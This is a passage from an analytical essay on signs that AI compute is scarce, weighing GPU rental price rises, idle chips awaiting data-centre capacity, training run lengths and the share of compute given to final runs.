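Rental prices are the easiest sign to observe. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia GPU by 17–21% on October 1, 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Prices for older chips are especially informative because they normally fall when a new generation comes out. The 22% rise in H100 rents that 정 reported in September made two options, renting and using older chips, more expensive at the same time.

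Prices are a noisy guide, though. H100 rents moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 an hour in the 30 days before that report, and they reflect demand from users as much as from training. A lasting rise in the price of large connected clusters would be better evidence of demand for training than a jump in hourly rates.

Chips sitting in storage suggest that companies are short of sites to run them. 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that AI companies held almost $350 billion of assets not yet in service. If that total grows faster than the companies' working capacity, older chips will help them little.

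Run lengths are harder to interpret, because outsiders need to know how long the largest runs are as well as whether they are still getting longer. If the largest runs level off at eight or nine months, developers have probably used up their room to extend them, but if they level off at three months, most of that room is left.

A rising share of compute for final runs would be the most direct sign, since it would show developers taking chips from research or users. But estimates as rough as Denain and Wu's for OpenAI could easily miss a doubling from 10% to 20%. The share might also rise simply because developers have a design they trust, rather than because chips are late.
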